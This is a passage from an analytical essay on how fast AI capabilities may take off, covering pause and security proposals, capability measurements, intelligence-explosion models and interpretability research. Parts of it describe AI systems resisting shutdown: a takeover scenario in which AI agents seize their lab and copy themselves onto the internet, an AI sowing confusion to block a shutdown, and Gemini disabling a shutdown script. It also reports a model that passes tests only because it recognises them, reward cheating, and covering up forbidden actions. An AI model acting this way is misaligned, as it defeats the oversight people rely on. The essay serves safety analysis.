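Sutskever also predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do, and that the field was returning to an age of research. Progress in 2026 was faster than that suggests. But if he is right that an important idea is missing, whoever finds it might get a large jump in capability without a matching increase in inputs. That would contradict the assumption of approximate continuity that Google DeepMind's plan depends on.

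### Christiano's route to similar advice

Paul Christiano, who redefined slow takeoff in 2018, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that unless labs slowed down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, by which he means AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

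Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for models that earn rewards by cheating will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The labs mostly hope that AI will find a way to do this during the intelligence explosion. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that things will probably end badly unless AI thinks of something clever that people have missed.

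Part of what alarmed him was the surge of AI-produced mathematics in October 2026, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's advances. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that he asked a Toronto audience what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but labs are also investing far more in automating it. The surge shows that a field can speed up suddenly. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method requires training a model.

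Christiano's advice now resembles that of people he used to argue with, but his picture of AI has changed less than his timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that picture remarkably close, apart from the timing, to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Even the "slow" takeoff he expected in 2018 was quick by ordinary standards. Smooth progress gives warnings, but they are useful only if people can act on one before the next arrives. Christiano thinks the labs' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for that.

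His new odds also give a lot of weight to what he used to call a fast takeoff. His 2018 definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before the economy explodes. At current growth rates, output rises by only about 12% in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy exploded soon afterwards, that doubling would not have happened first.

Christiano's proposal is still narrower than MIRI's. MIRI expects nobody to solve alignment soon, so it wants development to halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe, which it thinks may take generations. Christiano wants labs to pause one kind of work until they have fixed their security, because he thinks a lab with weak security may be unable to slow down later, even if it wants to.

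### Why security comes first

Christiano wants to pause algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for pre-training and reinforcement learning. He says outsiders have recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano described the intruders as "extremely unsophisticated actors" who still had enough access to take most of the algorithmic work. Better security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

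A lab that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose it is six months ahead, discovers that its newest model is dangerous, and stops to fix it. If nobody steals the model, the lab has about six months before a rival catches up. But if the chance of theft is 20% a month, the chance of getting through all six months without a theft is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A thief would have the same dangerous model and perhaps less interest in fixing it, and the lab would be under great pressure to resume development. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a plan to slow down at the critical moment does little good without security.

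Securing the weights isn't enough, because someone who steals the training methods can build a comparable model with enough chips. Methods are also harder to protect, since many employees need to know them and keep that knowledge when they change jobs. This is why Christiano would stop developing new methods for now instead of just guarding them better.

Security also matters if the model itself tries to steal its weights. In the scenario Häggström relays, a group of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself to outside computers, and spreads through the internet's infrastructure. Strong protection for the weights would hinder the copying, but a superhuman system already working inside the lab is much harder to stop than the intruders Christiano described.

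If securing a lab takes six to twelve months and superintelligence could arrive within twelve, a lab that waits for clearer signs of danger may not finish in time. Pausing algorithmic work now would leave less to steal and delay superintelligence.

But security can only preserve a lead, and the leads are short. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. On his view, good security makes a pause of months possible, but a longer one requires rivals to agree. He would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the companies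 would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### What a pause has to specify

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The systems for verifying this don't exist yet, and the company promised to help build them. It also said that a credible pause would have to settle what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. The offer settles none of these questions, so it is quite a weak commitment, and Anthropic can keep it without ever stopping. It is more useful as a description of what has to be built to make a pause credible.

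The trigger for stopping has to come early enough for a pause to help. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to restrain development as one of three things that safe AI depends on, along with progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risk. A lab that can stop but can't tell when it is in danger will probably stop too late, and one without any useful safety research to do will waste the time it gains. Amodei thinks the second problem made a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believes an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

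Anthropic thinks even detecting a violation of an agreement to stop would be much harder than detecting a violation of a missile treaty. Companies can hide training runs more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and the chips have many legitimate uses. Whoever secretly continues could also take the lead. Arms control treaties offer a precedent, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build.

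Detection also has to get faster as AI research does. If inspectors take two months to notice a secret project, the cheater gains two months of progress at today's pace, or twenty months' worth if AI has made research ten times faster. A delay that would be tolerable in a slow takeoff could therefore decide the race in a fast one. A game theory paper discussed in Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), supports the idea that detection speed matters. In its model of competing firms, fast enough detection makes stopping self-enforcing, because firms no longer gain by cheating. If the firms don't trust each other much, however, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

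Tracking chips could reveal a large training run but would do less to expose the small experiments behind algorithmic progress, which is what Christiano most wants to pause. Amodei's proposal of embedded evaluators would help expose them. Outside organizations such as METR would get ongoing access to a lab, much like employees, and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals and has since started working with such evaluators. This is a stronger step than the June offer because the company gives something up straight away.

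Evaluators can report a violation, but somebody else has to decide how to respond. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that decision to the industry, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that hold everyone in place. Amodei does want governments involved, partly because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without them.

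Anthropic says a lab that paused alone would mostly change which lab is in front. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a lab could announce a limited pause, define it in terms of its own teams, and resume if nobody followed. Its researchers would work on alignment and products in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a company can do this much sooner than it can negotiate a treaty. Irving also doubts that conditional offers like Anthropic's are easier to get from companies than pauses, because they require a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

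By November, Amodei seemed less interested in a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He favours legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This doesn't quite contradict the June offer, which depended on everyone else stopping too, but it makes Anthropic look much more willing to slow down than to stop.

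### If takeoff turns out to be slow

A lab gives up much less by preparing to stop than by stopping. It can secure its weights, admit evaluators and rehearse a shutdown while it keeps working. A halt delays economic benefits and medical advances that could save lives. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If only some countries stop, the others gain time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that drastic measures concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

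A rough calculation separates the two. Let a one-year worldwide halt cost 1 unit. Suppose it prevents harm worth 20 units if takeoff is fast and none if takeoff is slow, and preparing to halt costs 0.05. If q is the chance of a fast takeoff and d is the chance that a warning comes in time, then

value of halting now = 20q − 1

value of preparing and waiting = 19qd − 0.05

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Halt now | Prepare and wait, if warnings always come in time | Prepare and wait, if they come in time half the time |
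|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 2% | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

With these invented numbers, preparation is worthwhile even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, but halting now is not. At 10%, halting now beats waiting if warnings have less than about a 55% chance of coming in time. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how likely timely warnings are and how long alignment will take. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which matter most when takeoff is slow. In the bottom right case, preparation would lose its value if the world halted unnecessarily more than about one time in seven.

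Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about stopping unnecessarily, as she explains in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that a society that wanted AI would start building it again. Her argument about harm is persuasive if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near Christiano's figure. It is less persuasive under gradual diffusion, where a halt would prevent little harm and might entrench whoever enforced it.

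Weight security is the easiest part of this bet to justify if takeoff is slow, because it keeps criminals from stealing models and preserves the head start that defenders need to fix their software. MIRI suggests the rest of the off switch could have ordinary uses too, such as shutting down bots that spread false information during a health emergency, or AI systems stuck in loops that slow down the internet. Preparing also appeals to people who don't expect superintelligence next year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, but both think the world needs a plan that makes sense.

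However, stopping gets harder over time. The more hospitals, banks and power grids depend on AI, the more damage a shutdown would do, so MIRI wants to keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent on it. A capable AI could also make a shutdown harder on purpose. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano warns that it might recruit human allies and create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might be unable to tell a government regaining control of AI from one abusing its power. They would be more likely to believe officials if they already knew who could order a shutdown and on what evidence.

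## How fast and how smooth progress has been

How much a lab should spend on being able to stop depends on how quickly AI is improving and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The pace is fairly well documented, but the evidence on self-acceleration is thinner and comes mostly from companies with a stake in the answer.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of pace is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced it at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, mostly in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, the method amounts to fitting a curve of the form

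P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the fitted 3.6-month trend is probably the better guide.

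*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that horizons doubled about every 210 days over the longer run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The new figure is shorter, at about 110 days.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that spread would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would shift old and new models equally. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error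 that would change it. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, those tasks look shorter than they would for the average tester, and the true trend is faster than the measured one.

Equal multiples in task length may not be equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that nearly all tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models covered most of that easier range between March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks of about four minutes, and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in that year may come from the choice of tasks. That doesn't explain the growth since then, which has been on longer tasks,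 where difficulty rises fairly steadily with length.

Individual releases are weak evidence of how fast progress is. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take humans, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

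The larger limitation is that the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for that improvement.

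### A second yardstick

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. At the old pace, five points would take about four months. Such an index ranks models well, but a point at the top of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability as a point lower down, so one high score isn't much evidence of acceleration.

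An Epoch AI analysis of four measures gives better evidence. Progress on three of them sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There was a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times steeper than before. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning problems on which models can't use outside tools. Labs hadn't focused their recent training on that kind of work, but there was also too little early data to detect a change confidently.

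The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where labs can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much, and METR's results on judgement also suggest this.

### What Anthropic measured in its own offices

Determining whether AI is speeding up AI research requires data from inside a lab, because benchmarks can't show it. *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed set of such data that any lab has compiled.

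A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. The figure also includes code for jobs nobody would otherwise have done, such as a batch of over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. And engineers do more than write code. If writing code took half their time and became eight times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster.

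Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Another test gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup; in April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test allows a fair comparison among models and with people because everyone starts from the same code. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient that code is, and code that a lab's engineers have worked on for years is presumably much more efficient,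 so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement by picking out 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem and had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

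Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly, so beating them is easier than it sounds. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's move was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two win rates imply that Mythos Preview would have the better idea in more than half of all cases only if researchers were doing badly in over two thirds of them. The rise from 51% to 64% is decent evidence of improvement but poor evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

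METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how fast AI itself is getting better, which none of these numbers does. After three months inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of a year before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would have been 1.2. AI's help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

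Measures closer to actual progress show smaller gains. The amount of code rose eightfold, staff estimated that output rose fourfold, and the rate of improvement doubled. One would expect this if people, experiments or chips still slow much of the work.

METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a valuation it hoped would reach $1.4 trillion. Such a company benefits if its progress appears to be accelerating. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know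 how much they have to take on trust.

Other evidence suggests that the labs' use of AI has kept growing. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that Claude "led" over 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to over $7,000 during the summer. However, higher spending doesn't necessarily produce a proportional increase in discoveries.

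### When progress would feed on itself

A doubled pace is a large change, but it might happen only once. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. In the growth model from Google DeepMind's plan, once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, this happens only if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency (r > 1).

The table shows how much difference r makes over ten doublings of efficiency, a gain of about a thousandfold. It assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that λ, which measures how much extra effort speeds up research, is 0.6. Both numbers are invented. The r value of 0.83 is the estimate for computer chess that Shah and colleagues cite, and 1.5 represents a strong loop for comparison.

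| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6.5 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 26 days | 17 months |

Even a loop that is slowing down produces a thousandfold gain in under four years here, because it starts quickly. People tend to argue about whether r is above 1, which matters a great deal in the long run, but the starting pace can matter just as much over the first few years. A safety team would have serious trouble with the pace of progress in any row of the table.

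Nobody knows r for frontier AI, and the estimates from other fields fall on both sides of 1. If r is 0.83, it needs to rise by only a fifth for the loop to sustain itself. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a gap that wide suggests that the question can't yet be settled from the data. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last.

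The simple model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. A million AI researchers could produce ideas very quickly, but if testing an idea means training a model, most of the ideas will have to wait. More efficient software helps because each test then needs less compute. Better researchers might also choose better tests or learn more from small ones. The main dispute is whether these gains are enough to make up for limited chips. METR's finding that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute gives some support to the view that software can do a lot by itself. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply.

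*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that models like the one above neglect another limit, generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to build its successor. If each generation takes at least two months, there can be only six a year, however large each improvement is. Growth might still be faster than exponential, but it couldn't shoot up towards infinity at a particular date, as it does in those models when r is above 1, unless generation time shrank towards zero. The paper predicts that a burst of very fast progress will end when generations can't get any shorter.

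This is only partly reassuring, because a few generations, each much better than the last, could do plenty of harm. Progress would also look less continuous to the public, who would see a large jump with every release even if each step inside the lab were small.

If software improvements alone can't sustain the feedback loop, hardware improvements might. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI's improvements to software from its improvements to chip technology and to chip production. The hardware loops would presumably be slower because they require building factories, and that would give governments more time and more to inspect.

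### Forecasters with the same data

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, debated in November. Erdil told Patel, who hosted the debate, that they differ mainly on how likely they think a feedback loop is to run for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute before it fizzles out. He thinks the evidence justifies a probability of only 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that labs will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

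These positions are closer than they sound. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence that was four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't. The longer-range forecasts differ more, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Dwarkesh Patel came to expect faster progress during the autumn. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI made this progress without showing much ability to ask profound new questions. Patel thinks AI research needs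 that ability even less than mathematics does, because labs mainly care whether a method works, and they can measure that.

A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining the measure is most of the work, since a model will exploit any flaw in it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that gains in general learning ability show up on many tests at once, which makes them harder to fake. This is a good answer for pre-training methods but a weaker one for qualities like trustworthiness or sound judgement. METR's experiment supports Wu's point here, because designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure, and the models produced nothing METR could use.

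Smith summarizes Naam's case in four main points: AI can automate only short pieces of research; each gain in AI ability produces a smaller speedup than the last; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money; and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, badly weakens the last point. The first is getting weaker as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. The two points about diminishing returns still stand, and they count most against a runaway loop. They don't imply slow progress, and Naam himself expects AI to advance incredibly rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology. Lambert (2026) argues similarly in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

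People who expected more AI progress have so far forecast it better. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, while a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has held up surprisingly well. This is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because extending a trend is a different skill from predicting when it will break. Recent changes of mind are also not all independent evidence. Many of the forecasters Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Quickly, There's No Time* revised their dates in response to the same partly redacted report, METR's assessment.

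### Speed, smoothness and diffusion

The data strongly support rapid and accelerating progress on checkable tasks. If the 3.6-month doubling continues, the 27-hour horizon will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The data don't yet support the conclusion that progress is running away. A shift to a shorter doubling time would be expected early in an explosion, but also if labs had found a better training method and then kept improving at a steady rate.

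The evidence mostly suggests that progress has been continuous. Reasoning models caused a modest jump on several measures. Labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, but ryan_greenblatt saw no very large leaps as a result. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, which is evidence against one lab leaping far ahead of the rest.

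Smooth growth can still feel sudden to anyone waiting for a particular ability. If b is 1 in the horizon formula, a model succeeds 11% of the time on a task eight times longer than its horizon. After six doublings of the horizon, which take less than two years at 3.6 months each, the success rate on that task is 89%. A lab that tests for a dangerous skill can see the skill coming only if it pays attention while the success rate is still low.

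The measurements are least informative about diffusion. METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index measure what models can do, regardless of how widely they are used. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI do show AI spreading very fast, but inside companies that build it, employ programmers and don't need a regulator's approval to use it. Even Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything outside well-defined coding and similar work. Fast progress in the labs is compatible with the slow economic change that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and both seem to be happening now.

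Some observations over the next year or two would help to separate the scenarios:

| | Would favour a faster or more abrupt takeoff | Would favour a slower or smoother one |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Progress at a lab rises well above twice its old rate as AI leads more of the research | AI leads most of the research and the rate stays near two |
| Smoothness | A model lands far above the trend without a matching rise in compute or research effort | Rivals keep matching each record within weeks |
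| Diffusion | Productivity growth picks up in industries far from software | Horizons reach months while productivity barely moves |

METR could gather the first of these by repeating its assessment at Anthropic every few months, preferably with fewer redactions. A lab could test the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo more directly. It could hold one research group's supply of chips constant for half a year, give the group each new model as it arrived, and publish whether the group's discoveries came faster.

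## Interpretability and alignment training under slow and fast takeoff

Nobody yet knows whether AI research will start to accelerate itself, but labs have to choose their safety projects now. Interpretability and alignment training are two of the longest-running, and both depend on whether lessons from today's models hold for much stronger ones. In a slow takeoff, researchers get many chances to test the lessons from one generation of models on the next, while in a fast takeoff they might get two or three.

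Interpretability requires less to carry over than alignment training does. A team can discard everything it knew about an old model and run its tools again on the new one, so only the tools have to keep working. With alignment training, good behavior has to carry over from the limited range of situations a model is trained on to all others, including some that no weaker model ever faced, such as a real chance to escape human control.

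### Why behaviour isn't enough

When Anthropic set out its portfolio in 2023, it called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet". It made the bet because of a weakness in tests such as "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave. A model with good aims will pass, but so will one that behaves well only because it recognises the trap. Anthropic hoped that researchers could eventually audit a model by reading what it does, as programmers review code, instead of running it and watching for misbehaviour.

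Something like this happened in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic identified a pattern of internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

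This is good evidence for the 2023 argument, since looking inside the model showed that the ordinary tests had failed. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and an aim nobody had thought of would be much harder to find this way.

### A race with the models

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, even in very advanced systems. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If AI arrived then and the scan took five to ten years, the scan would come three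 to nine years after the AI it was meant to check.

To close the gap, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability mature. Two years wouldn't cover even a three-year gap, so the plan still required the research to move much faster than he expected.

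A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, most of which seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and therefore stores them in overlapping combinations. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the network's activity into cleaner "features". Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so these features covered perhaps 3% of the model's concepts at best.

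In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that goal still looked far out of reach and that AGI might be fairly close. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving scores for how faithfully the features reproduced a network's activity, but later concluded that it had learned little from those scores and more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, which is necessary when searching for a model's hidden aims.

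The team now starts from a problem it expects to matter for AGI, finds a version of it in current models, and tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

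Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious vision is "probably dead", as Wiblin put it when introducing an interview with him. One commenter on the team's post objected to the change, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only projects that would produce results within ten years, and complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up". The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to keep doing it. So the dispute is partly about takeoff speed, since following one's curiosity is a much better policy with decades left than with two years.

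Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Another is that the team has real incidents to investigate, including attacks on outside systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The 18-month horizon suggests that the team expects dangerous AI soon, although many unexplained incidents would justify that horizon under any scenario.

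### Are neurons readable after all?

The case for ambitious interpretability got stronger while the labs were lowering their aims. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped find. The most famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review.

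He explains much of the remaining mess by how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its tasks were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak a response can be and still be included.

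Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for a password-cracking tool and for a book of the Bible, which seem unrelated. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the book is John's Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

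It is harder to know whether this holds as models grow. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model, and reports a similar test on 23 open models of different sizes. The test switches off all but the strongest neurons and measures how many a model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. So a stronger model may be no more tangled than a weaker one and still take far more work to interpret. AI can do much of that work, so I'd guess the number of neurons is a less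 worrying obstacle than tangling would be.

Some experts are unimpressed by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because researchers can know what each neuron does without understanding how the neurons together produce a model's behavior. A decision to deceive, for example, might involve thousands of neurons that each have a harmless function.

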